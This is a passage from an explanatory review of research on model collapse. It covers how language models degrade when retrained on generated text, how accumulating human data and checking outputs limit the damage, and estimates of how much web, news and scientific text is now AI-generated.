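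Some of the measured loss may be in following instructions, since a model that fails in one prompt format but succeeds in another still has the fact. On American history questions, with 50% generated text in the training data, accuracy fell to about chance by round 6 when the prompt included worked examples, by round 7 with a plain question and by round 8 when the prompt asked for a short answer.

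Keisha and her co-authors slowed the decline by training only on passages related to the test subject. For world religions, accuracy then fell at a rate that would total less than one percentage point over fifteen rounds, compared with about 13 points for general Wikipedia text. They tried this for only one subject, and the result doesn't show what happened to knowledge the narrower text left out.

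In other experiments, models lost facts at different rates. Accuracy barely fell in the experiment by Sumit and his co-authors, perhaps because their model kept training on trivia questions similar to those in the test. Le's models lost many of the facts about invented people, some of whom appeared only about once in the training text. Facts that appear many times in the training text probably last much longer than those that appear once or twice.

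### The order of loss

Rare words seem to disappear first, then syntax and facts deteriorate, and fluency goes last. This order is inferred from separate experiments, because none of these studies tracked all four in the same series of models. Le's first copy of OPT-125m had already lost a quarter of the rare words. In the experiments by Guo et al., variety in wording and sentence structure declined, while variety in meaning was more stable. Gemma's confident errors appeared after several rounds, but its sentences remained fluent long after that if enough human text was present. Placing syntax before facts would be a guess, since no study measured both in one model.

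Fluency can also decline early. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages, using 2,100 texts per round and starting each round from a fresh copy of the pretrained model. They sampled at temperature 1 with top-p at 95% and tracked the share of four-word sequences that were unique. With independent random draws, five of the models changed slowly. Over three rounds, the perplexity of their text, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, rose by a third at the least and roughly doubled at the most.

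The other three models became incoherent. IBM's Granite-3.3-2B produced word salad in the second round and strings of brackets and punctuation in the third, while two Qwen models drifted into word lists and switched languages. Almost every four-word sequence was still unique, so the diversity score stayed near its maximum. The program penalised words that a text had already used, which may have pushed the models towards odd vocabulary. Liu and Han didn't test whether their training recipe caused the incoherence.

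### Several models learning from one another

The web contains text from many models, and one model's output could in principle supply what another has lost. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided 800,000 tokens of WikiText-2 among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2. In each of ten rounds, they fine-tuned every copy on its share and used beam search to generate continuations of passages from that share. They then pooled and shuffled all the continuations and divided them equally among the copies for the next round. They measured the models' average perplexity on human-written test text.

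A single model trained on all the data did best for the first two or three rounds, but splitting the data among four models gave the best average over ten rounds. The group of sixteen started with the highest perplexity because each model had little data, but it improved over time while the single model got much worse. With the larger OPT-350m, sixteen models did best over ten rounds. Adding 10% of the original text each round, or sampling at temperature 1 instead of using beam search, narrowed the gap, but the best number of models still grew with the number of rounds.

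Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that mirrors its own distribution and more from text written by a differently trained model. Splitting the data among sixteen models also gives each one less opportunity to learn bad habits from the text, because each trains on only a sixteenth of it. Hodel and West concluded from follow-up tests that neither the amount of data per model nor overfitting fully accounted for the benefit. They measured perplexity, which shows how well the models predict human writing but indicates little about how varied the models' own writing is.

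Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, measured how alike the models became. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, on science questions and another on school mathematics. Both copies were also trained on the same collection of books. They then ran fifteen rounds in which each model's training text was half original human text and half pooled output from the two models.

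Each model got better at the other's subject. The science model's loss (its average prediction error per token) fell from 2.0 to 1.4 on mathematics, and the mathematics model's loss fell from 3.7 to 3.0 on science. Each model's loss on its own subject rose by only about 0.1. When the mathematics model was trained on generated text alone, its loss on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

The two models' outputs also became more similar. Their cosine similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. On the shared books it rose from 0.50 to 0.64, but it reached 0.59 when the models trained without any generated text, so much of that increase came from training on the same human books.

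If several models resist collapse because they differ, this convergence should eventually remove that advantage. Hodel and West saw no sign of this in twenty rounds with OPT-125m, where the best number of models was still increasing. Neither team compared the variety of a whole group's writing with the variety of a single model's writing. The evidence so far is that learning from other models can slow the deterioration and spread knowledge, but it also makes the models more alike.

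### How far the results carry

Some of the fastest collapses may be caused by how the software sets the random seed, which fixes the sequence of random draws used to pick tokens. Liu and Han varied only the seed when training StableLM-2-1.6B. With the same seed in every round, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds. It ended at 95% with a new seed each round and stayed at 99.9% with a separate seed for every text.

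The cause is how vLLM, a popular program for running language models, handles seeds. If a user sets one seed for a batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same random draws, so the same unlikely word can be chosen at the same position in many unrelated texts. Training then makes that word more probable, and identical draws in the next round make it likely to be chosen again. After three rounds, a single phrase appeared in nearly every text. The fault sharply reduced variety in seven of the eight models, and giving each text its own seed kept variety at 98% or above in all seven.

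Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the released data of a peer-reviewed study by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, who trained the much larger Gemma-2-27B on its own output. In one round, three quarters of the training texts appeared 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't claim this changed the study's conclusions. The fault can't explain the *Nature* result or the result of Hodel and West's main experiment, because beam search makes no random draws.

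Temperature also has a large effect. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) repeatedly added generated text to the training data of an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Its loss on human text rose about ninety times faster at temperature 0.7 than at 1. They did the same with GPT-2 at temperature 0.8, and after fifteen rounds its perplexity on WikiText-2 was about 1,960. By comparison, the perplexity of OPT-125m, a model of nearly the same size, rose by no more than 28 points on WikiText-2 in nine rounds. Also training GPT-2 on samples drawn at a temperature above 1 halved its perplexity to 980, which is still very poor.

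The experiments show no clear trend with model size that could be extrapolated to current commercial models, which are far larger than the ones tested. In Hodel and West's experiment, a single OPT-350m deteriorated more than a single OPT-125m, whereas Liu found that clause structure deteriorated less in Pythia-2.8B than in the smaller GPT-2. Vu and her co-authors got broadly similar results from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

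Researchers rarely repeat pretraining because it takes so long. Benati and his co-authors needed about 42 hours on four A100 processors to pretrain GPT-2, but only about ten minutes for one round of generating text and retraining. Pretrained weights seemed to limit the loss of rare words in Le's tests, so fine-tuning experiments probably understate what would happen to a model that learned everything from generated text. Training only on the latest output overstates the harm, because developers normally keep the human text they already have.

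## How human text and checking prevent collapse

Many of the experiments so far used replacement, which discards the human text after the first round. A developer with a large collection of human writing has little reason to discard it when generated text arrives. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original text plus everything earlier models generated. A fixed-budget scheme keeps the same growing pool but trains each model on a random sample of constant size, because computing power may not grow as fast as the pool.

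### Why errors stop adding up

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement and accumulation in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns d weights from T real examples, whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². It then generates T new labels, with fresh noise of the same variance, to train the next model. The test error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the noise-free true values.

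Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already worked out the error after n rounds of replacement. Gerstgrasser and his co-authors added the formula for accumulation:

- Replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- Accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Both formulas share one factor, the first model's error. Under replacement, each new model starts from its predecessor's weights and adds its own random shift. The shifts are independent, so their variances add, and after n rounds the error is n times the first model's error.

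When data accumulates, training on the older data alone would reproduce the previous model's weights. The newest batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise moves the weights 1/n as much. Squaring this gives the newest round's contribution to the error, 1/n².

These contributions have a finite sum because they shrink quickly. From the second round on, each contribution, 1/n², is less than 1/(n − 1) − 1/n. These differences add up to 1 because the other terms cancel, so all the later rounds together contribute less than the first. The total approaches π²/6, or about 1.645. After a hundred rounds, the error is 1.63 times its starting value under accumulation and 100 times under replacement.

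By then only 1% of the accumulated data is real. The error stays bounded even as this share approaches zero, because each round's new noise is spread over more old data. A larger dataset isn't enough by itself to bound the error. If the nth model trains on n times as many examples as the first, all generated by its predecessor, the rounds add error in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The total grows without limit, but so slowly that after a hundred rounds it is only 5.2 times the first round's error.

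Collapse can also be prevented by increasing the number of generated examples fast enough from round to round. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), when errors vary randomly in direction, the estimates stay near the truth if that number grows slightly faster than linearly, as t^(1+s), where t is the round and s is any positive number. When each round adds a large error in the same direction, the number must grow as t^(2+s). With s = 0.5, the hundredth round would need 1,000 times as many examples as the first in the random case and 100,000 times as many in the biased case. Keeping the old data instead would take far less computation.

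Accumulation also protects rare words. Of the thousand words that each made up 1 in 100,000 of the text, about 160 remained after ten rounds of replacement. Under accumulation, all thousand stay in the training data because no text is deleted. Their frequencies still drift, but each new batch has less influence than the last.

When each model trains on a fixed-size sample from the accumulated pool, the pool still contains every word, but a sample of 100,000 words will miss at least 37% of the thousand rare words on average. A later sample can include the missing words again, which is impossible when each generation's data replaces the previous data.

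### Language models under the three schemes

Gerstgrasser and his co-authors also pretrained language models from scratch in every round, which was feasible because the largest had only 125 million parameters. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself generated.

The loss on the original stories rose from round to round when newly generated text replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to that data. By round eight, one model trained with replacement was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Enlarging the all-generated dataset to the size of the accumulated one slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, as the regression result predicts.

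In the experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and the images became less varied. The models still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. A nearly stable average error can therefore hide the loss of rare features.

In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, Nvidia's dataset of requests and responses. Each round added about 12,500 examples. Over ten rounds, the loss on real data rose when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated. Part of the decline in the largest model may come from the shared-seed fault that Liu and Han suspected. The same contrast appeared in experiments without language models.

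One of those experiments used the bell curve, whose variance vanishes under replacement. Kazdan and his co-authors proved that under accumulation the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) times the original variance, where n is the number of points added per round. This is 98.4% of the original for n = 100 and 84% for n = 10.

Experiments with the fixed budget covered five settings, including fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 and pretraining on TinyStories. The loss was higher than under accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. When all batches are the same size, only about a tenth of the tenth model's training sample comes from the original data. The loss probably levels off because each model's sampling errors enter a pool that already contains many earlier batches, so later models inherit only a small part of those errors.

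Kazdan and his co-authors trained the smallest Gemma on many mixtures of real and generated examples, and found that the number of real examples and their share of the total both affected the loss. The number alone explained 59% of the variation in loss, and the share alone explained 34%. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 generated ones reduced the loss. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding generated ones almost always increased it. They filtered the generated text only by length, so a developer who selects for quality might get better results.

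### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. In their analysis, a training set that is only 1% generated can be enough to cause collapse. They studied a single round of linear regression on a mixture of real and generated examples. When the number of examples n is large compared with the number of weights d, the test error is approximately

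σ²d/n + p²c²

Here p is the generated share of the data, and c² measures how far the generated labels systematically differ from the true ones. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. If p stays fixed, the error falls toward p²c² but not below it.

The floor can be very low. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 weights. With 1% generated data, the floor is 0.0001, which the first term doesn't reach until there are a million examples. With 10%, the floor is 0.01, which the first term reaches at 10,000 examples. The claim about 1% is correct as datasets keep growing, but in this example a developer with 50,000 examples would hardly notice the effect of 1% generated data.

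Giving the generated examples less weight doesn't remove the floor unless their weight approaches zero. Discarding them requires recognising them. Xie and Hu's review lists watermarking as one method, in which a developer builds detectable patterns into a model's output.

To test the idea on text, Dohmatob and his co-authors trained GPT-2 on BabiStories, another model-written collection of children's stories, mixed with GPT-2's imitations of those stories. Even a moderate share of imitations slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually but did not report a plateau in this experiment.

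Both results can be true because Gerstgrasser's team asked whether the error stays bounded over many rounds, while Dohmatob's asked whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. The formula for accumulation also shows that the error doesn't fall. After a hundred rounds, the dataset is a hundred times its original size. That much real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its starting value, but with accumulated generated data it is 63% higher than at the start. The generated text did little harm, but it added no new information about the true weights.

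The word "collapse" obscures this difference because it has several definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues group eight of them into three families: error on real data rises, the distribution loses its original shape, or additional data becomes less useful. Accumulation prevents unlimited growth in error, but a 63% increase still counts as collapse under the strictest definition in the first family. The floor in *Strong Model Collapse* belongs to the third family.

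The families can also differ within one calculation. When researchers repeatedly refit a bell curve under replacement, its distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and his co-authors point out that the drifting mean causes this growth, rather than the vanishing variance.

They conclude that the best-known catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of earlier data, but that losing the tails of the distribution is a real risk. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also co-wrote both accumulation studies, so this conclusion isn't independent of them. It does fit the face-image evidence, where the error rose only slowly while minor details disappeared.

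### How little real data is enough

Accumulation keeps all the original data. In *Lost in Retraining* (2025), Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi asked how little outside data could prevent collapse. They studied exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes word-frequency tables and the bell curve. *Physical Review Letters* published a later version in 2026, with Giovanni di Sarra added as an author.

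In one setup, each new model is fitted to M outputs from the current model plus m examples from an outside source. With no outside examples and maximum-likelihood fitting, the model's averages drift from round to round until they reach a value they can't leave, such as zero for a word's frequency. In several models, adding just one outside example per round prevents this, however large M is.

One outside example matters here even among a billion, although it would make no practical difference in ordinary statistics. With M examples, the outside one pulls the model towards the real data with a strength proportional to 1/M, and the variance of the random drift is also proportional to 1/M. Making M larger therefore slows both down without changing the balance between them.

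A model can avoid permanent collapse and still be a poor copy of human text. For example, a chatbot might open its replies with either "Sure" or "Great question", which people use equally often. Under Jangjoo and colleagues' formula, one new human reply per round makes every share of "Sure" from 0 to 100% equally likely in the long run. With ten per round, the share stays between about 30% and 70% most of the time.

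Rare phrases fare worse than common ones. If a phrase opens 1% of human replies and each round includes one human reply, the same formula puts the model's use of it below 0.1% about 90% of the time. The phrase can always return, but users would seldom see it. Keeping rare phrases in regular use takes many more human replies than preventing their permanent loss.

A prior, which is an assumption about which parameter values are plausible, can sometimes prevent collapse without outside data by penalising other values. In a model of interacting on-off units, a penalty on large parameters was enough. In a Poisson model, which describes counts, the average fell to zero despite the researchers' chosen prior, but one outside data point per round prevented this. A prior also contains no human text. It keeps the model moving among the values it favours, which may have little to do with how people write.

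King's College London announced that a single outside data point prevented collapse "in all cases", but the 2025 paper states that the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. Large neural networks also have far more parameters than the theory assumes. Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and says the group hopes to test larger networks.

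### Checking as a substitute for human text

Human text prevents collapse by supplying information that the model's own output lacks. A checker can also supply information, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a transformer trained to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a problem whose answers a program can check.

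The model's first answer was within 1% of the correct one 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time. But the model couldn't reliably identify the accurate candidates. The candidate it assigned the highest probability was within 1% of the correct answer only 19.2% of the time.

Feng and her co-authors then calculated how reliable a checker has to be. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability p, and the checker keeps a fraction φ of the correct answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Correct answers are in the majority after checking if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that p must be below

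p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

In a simplified two-way classification task with unlimited generated data, a new model becomes perfectly accurate when the share of the generator's answers that are wrong is below a threshold, and gets everything wrong when the share is above it. Without checking, the threshold is one half. A checker that keeps 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to three quarters, so a generator that is usually wrong can still produce useful training data.

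Real tasks have no such sudden jump, but checking still made a large difference on the eigenvalue task. A new model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, which had learned from only 200,000 correct ones. A perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. With ten million examples, the new model began to beat the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that keeps every correct answer and lets through just over half of the wrong ones.

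Feng and her co-authors also tested checking on news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a large collection of articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They scored each generated summary by its word overlap with the professional one and kept the top eighth. A model trained on the selected summaries did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. Because the check relied on the professional summaries, the result shows how much good material the generated text contained, but not how a developer could find it without human help.

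Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama-2, but was not better at selecting them. Selecting with Llama-3 worked about as well as selecting at random. When Llama-2 selected its own most predictable summaries, a model trained on them outperformed Llama-2. Feng and her co-authors attribute this improvement to new information in the additional articles and to the selection of easier examples.

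These tests covered only one round of selection and measured accuracy, not variety. Repeatedly selecting the most predictable text would probably narrow a model's output much as a low temperature does.

Yi, Liu and colleagues extended the question to repeated retraining in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They found that an external checker, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse by adding information in each round. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* proposes editing individual tokens in human text instead of using fully generated text, and proves that the test error then has a finite upper bound.

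### What publication rewards

On the web, editors, ranking systems and people choosing which draft to post all check text. Riis analysed how such choices affect the text that later models learn from. In this analysis, models predict each token from a short context but can also look L tokens ahead before choosing. They train on a shared body of text and add their output to it.

Some patterns in text extend beyond a short context. In a rhyming poem, for example, the last word of a line depends on a word many places earlier, so a model that uses only the two previous words can't reproduce the rhyme reliably. Riis calls a body of text shallow if a short-context model could reproduce all its patterns, so that looking further ahead brings no benefit. Riis measures this with the KL divergence between the published text and what the short-context model would produce, which is zero for shallow text.

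Riis's Theorem 2 distinguishes two kinds of publication. In descriptive publication, models publish whatever they generate, so the published text reflects what is already common. The only stable outcomes are then shallow, and looking ahead becomes useless because the structure it could have used has disappeared.

In normative publication, a rule favours text for its quality, correctness or novelty. If the rule requires structure that a short-context model can't produce, the stable outcome keeps some of that structure, and the divergence stays above zero but can't exceed L log₂ s bits, where s is the number of distinct tokens. The theorem covers gradual rules, which make better text more likely to appear, but it doesn't cover every rule with a sharp cutoff.

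In an example with five distinct tokens and two steps of lookahead, the upper limit is 4.64 bits. Over 40 rounds, the divergence fell to almost zero under descriptive publication and settled at 2.57 bits under normative publication.

Filtering can preserve deeper structure while reducing variety. When Riis filtered text from the Conan Doyle model for continuations that the model could keep extending without backing off to shorter contexts, the output became more repetitive.

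Filtering for correctness can also remove useful material. A published proof usually omits the failed attempts. This helps a model learn what a finished proof looks like but gives it fewer examples of how to find one.

The selection criterion matters as much as the strength of the selection. A compiler rejects code that doesn't compile, whatever its style. An editor or a reward model may also select for a certain tone, and repeated selection can then replace random drift with a consistent shift towards that tone.

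### When to expect collapse

Error is expected to keep growing when every round discards the original data and the number of generated samples doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. The outcomes below assume sampling at temperature 1 and fitting without a consistent bias.

| Training data in each round | Average error | Rare text |
|---|---|---|
| Latest generated text only, same amount each round | Keeps growing | Disappears permanently |
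| Latest generated text only, amount proportional to the round number | Keeps growing, but slowly | Disappears eventually |
| All text so far | Levels off | Stays in the data, though its frequency can change |
| Fixed-size sample of all text so far | Usually levels off, at a higher value | Often missing from a sample, but can return |
| Ever-larger dataset with a constant generated share | Falls to a floor that depends on the share and its quality | Becomes less common if the generator underproduces it |
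| Generated text that passed a reliable outside check | Can fall below the generator's error | Survives only if the checker accepts it |

Accumulating data protects less well against a consistent bias than against random errors. Random errors partly cancel, but sampling at a temperature below 1 favours common text in every round. The nth batch's influence on the accumulated data shrinks as 1/n, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the bias keeps building up.

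In the earlier example of two phrasings at temperature 0.9, ten rounds of replacement cut the rarer one from 9% of the text to about 0.14%. Under accumulation with equal batches, it would fall to about 6% after ten rounds and 3% after a hundred. This agrees with the long-run result that Marchi and his co-authors proved. Gerstgrasser and his co-authors saw no rise in loss under accumulation even at temperature 0.3, but an effect this gradual could easily be missed in a few rounds. Over many rounds, a developer who samples at low temperature would need a continuing supply of new human text, or a checker that favours what the sampling leaves out.

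## Generated text on the web and in users' writing

Language models outside the laboratory would collapse only if a good deal of generated text reached the sources developers use for training data. The most important source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies billions of public webpages about once a month. Developers train many widely used language models on filtered versions of it.

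### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that a language model had written or revised text on about 24% of pages in the August 2026 Common Crawl snapshot. The figure was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots up to that date. To do this, they sorted websites into six tiers by how many well-linked sites link to them, then sampled sites within each tier and pages within each site. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

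Two detectors scored the pages. Open Pangram is a language model fine-tuned to tell human text from generated text. Binoculars, which scored only pages containing English, looks for text that is unusually predictable to language models. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published generated text, and Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0%. Each also missed over a quarter of the generated text in one English test set. Visokay and his co-authors corrected for both kinds of error and got a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. That range looks too narrow, because in their fitted model Binoculars flagged generated webpages hardly more often than human ones, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

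The Pew Research Center used the same archive and main detector but got a much lower figure. Pew's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Open Pangram had flagged about 1% of pages in crawls from before ChatGPT, and Pew advises treating some of those flags as false alarms. Pew did not correct for generated pages that the detector missed. If the detector catches 72% of them, as it did in the English test set, correcting for both errors raises the estimate only to about 13%. Most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps Pew's different cut-off for flagging a page or its inclusion of short pages and text outside the main article. For English pages, estimates from a tenth to a third are currently defensible.

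The share of generated text is higher among new pages, because many pages on the web are older than ChatGPT. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took the earliest saved copies of English pages that entered the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each through Pangram v3, a commercial detector, and did not correct for its errors. By mid-2025 it classified about 35% of new sites as generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT. Pew also found 35% among the pages in its July 2026 sample that were dated after ChatGPT's release. The match is partly coincidence, because Pew's figure covers more than three years of pages and only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

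Looser definitions give much larger numbers. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a study by Ahrefs, a marketing software company, in which 74.2% of new webpages contained AI-generated material.

A developer's exposure to generated text also depends on which pages it keeps. Visokay and his co-authors put the share at 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The two least-linked tiers, which consist largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for 79% of the growth since December 2021. In the most-linked tier, the share had reached 11.6%. A developer that favours well-linked sites will collect less generated text. Favouring long pages could have the opposite effect, since the share was 30.2% on pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% on the shortest ones.

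### Newspapers, reference works and scientific papers

Edited publications contain generated text too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector Pangram classified about 9% as partly or fully generated. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed AI use, so a developer could not have removed most of these articles by looking for labels.

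*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that AI wrote over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles. The estimate came from GPTZero, another detector, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of older articles. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that AI generated up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and roughly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases in late 2024. These press release figures are shares of text, unlike the web figures, which are shares of pages.

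Science has the highest figure. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) examined 1.2 million open-access papers using 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became more common in abstracts after chatbots appeared, rather than a detector. They used each word's frequency in 2018–2022 to project how many later papers would have contained it if nobody had used a language model.

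Let p be the projected share of papers containing a word, q the observed share and β the unknown share of papers written with a model's help. Even if every assisted paper contained the word, q could be at most (1 − β)p + β. Rearranging gives

β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p)

For "these" in abstracts from December 2025, p was 0.33 and q was 0.50, so a model had helped with at least 25% of abstracts. This lower bound gets closer to the true figure when researchers count papers containing any word from a large set, because almost every assisted paper then contains at least one of the words. For full papers in December 2025, this method gave a lower bound of 89%.

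A paper counts toward the 89% even if only one paragraph was edited with a language model. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. The method has no false-positive rate in the usual sense, but its estimates depend on the projection, so if scientists have started using "delves" on their own, the method counts their writing as assisted.

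*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a far lower figure for medical articles. A detector flagged 11.2% of them in March 2025, compared with monthly rates of 0 to 2.2% before chatbots were popular. But it also flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model. Some of the difference between the figures comes from their dates, and much of the rest probably comes from light editing, which changes word frequencies without making a whole article look generated.

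Methods based on word frequencies can also mistake human writing for generated text. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports a test on scientific papers from before language models were in use. One word-frequency method attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to a model, while Pangram flagged none. Holzwarth and her co-authors reduce this risk by taking their baseline from earlier papers in the same collection.

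### What people do with a model's drafts

Much generated text reaches the web only after a person has cut or rewritten parts of it. Visokay and co-authors tested detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with current models. The median share of tokens produced by the model was 77%. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars 34%, so whether such writing counts as machine-written depends heavily on the detector.

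The text that returns to training therefore mixes model output with people's edits and choices. Writers who correct a false claim or add a local detail supply information that the model lacked, much as an outside checker does, but keeping whichever draft sounds smoothest passes on a preference for that tone. Writers may also change their own habits. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a study of unscripted speech in which words typical of language models became more common after ChatGPT's release. The study also found that people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure to them. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that this loop between people and models can continue even if nobody retrains a model. People's preferences may also move towards the model's output, an assumption that Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) make in their mathematical model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with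 Co-Evolving Human Preferences*.

Bestvater and his co-authors studied webpages published since ChatGPT's release. Em dashes were about twice as common in 2026 as in 2023, and Oxford commas were 63% more common. The pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but was still rare. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million scientific articles. The terms generally became more common up to 2024, but in 2025 some declined while others kept rising. Newer models may use different words, and some writers now avoid the best-known ones.

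Biomedical writing has also become more similar across countries. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used the marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them at nearly the same rate. Individual authors may well have gained vocabulary from a model, because many of these words, such as "exacerbating", are uncommon, but the differences between authors have shrunk.

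Experiments on assisted writing show a similar pattern. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises one in which Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with a model trained to follow instructions, and the essays became less diverse across writers. In another, Doshi and Hauser gave some people story ideas from a model, and these people's stories were individually better but more similar to one another.

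Satharasi and Iyengar cite a meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues, who combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI help did 0.27 standard deviations better on creative tasks than people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. Both effects can occur together because a model tends to suggest similar ideas to different people. If a hundred writers get the same clever plot twist from a model, every story may improve while the collection becomes more repetitive.

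Writing assistance can also push text in a particular direction. In experiments that Liapis and Panagopoulos review, predictive text made image captions shorter and more predictable, and AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western styles. A model set up to favour one side of a debate changed the arguments people wrote and the opinions they later reported. Most of these experiments last a single session, so they show little about how someone writes after a year of daily use.

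Evidence from the open web is weaker. Dolezal and his co-authors turned pages into vectors and found that the average similarity in meaning between AI-generated or AI-assisted pages was 33% higher than between other pages. Both averages were low, at 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Length may account for part of the difference. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that such scores depend strongly on text length. The AI pages also had a much higher average positivity score, 0.70 compared with 0.34.

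One study found no statistically significant loss of stylistic variety as AI text became more common, although 83% of the Americans it surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. Its test compared only 33 monthly samples, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most research on diversity compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. These comparisons don't show how varied the mixed text that users publish is. It could be more varied than the AI text or more uniform than the human text, depending on how users edit it.

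### Generated text in pretraining

Developers also deliberately add generated text to training data, choosing the generator, the prompts and the proportion. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from scratch to see which mixtures help. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 200 billion tokens.

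A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral wrote three kinds of text for them. For the first, it rewrote webpages in clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's, and for the second, it recast webpages as questions and answers. For the third, it wrote new textbook chapters on topics seeded with keywords from the web. Kang and co-authors mixed each kind with ordinary webpages and measured the trained models' loss on a varied collection of other text. With 1-billion-parameter models, the results compared with training on webpages alone were:

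| Generated text | All of the data | Two thirds | One third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased webpages | About the same | Better | Better |
| New textbook chapters | Clearly worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

When one third of a large training set was rephrased text, models reached a given loss five to ten times faster than when they trained on webpages alone. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models trained on little data, and it rose with scale.

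The difference probably arises because a rephrased page keeps the facts and subject of the human-written original, while a new textbook chapter keeps only a few keywords and the generator supplies the rest. In terms of repeated training, rephrasing brings in outside information each time. It can still wear away the original author's style, which may not show up in the loss.

Kang and co-authors conclude that textbook mixtures show patterns that theories of model collapse predict, while rephrased text does not. Their evidence for collapse is that loss is higher when textbooks make up much or all of the data, especially when there is little data overall. But they also project from fitted curves that, with unlimited data and model size, training only on textbooks would give a lower loss than training only on webpages. That is hard to reconcile with *Strong Model Collapse*, in which generated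 data leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The projection extends far beyond the models they trained, so it is weak evidence against the theory.

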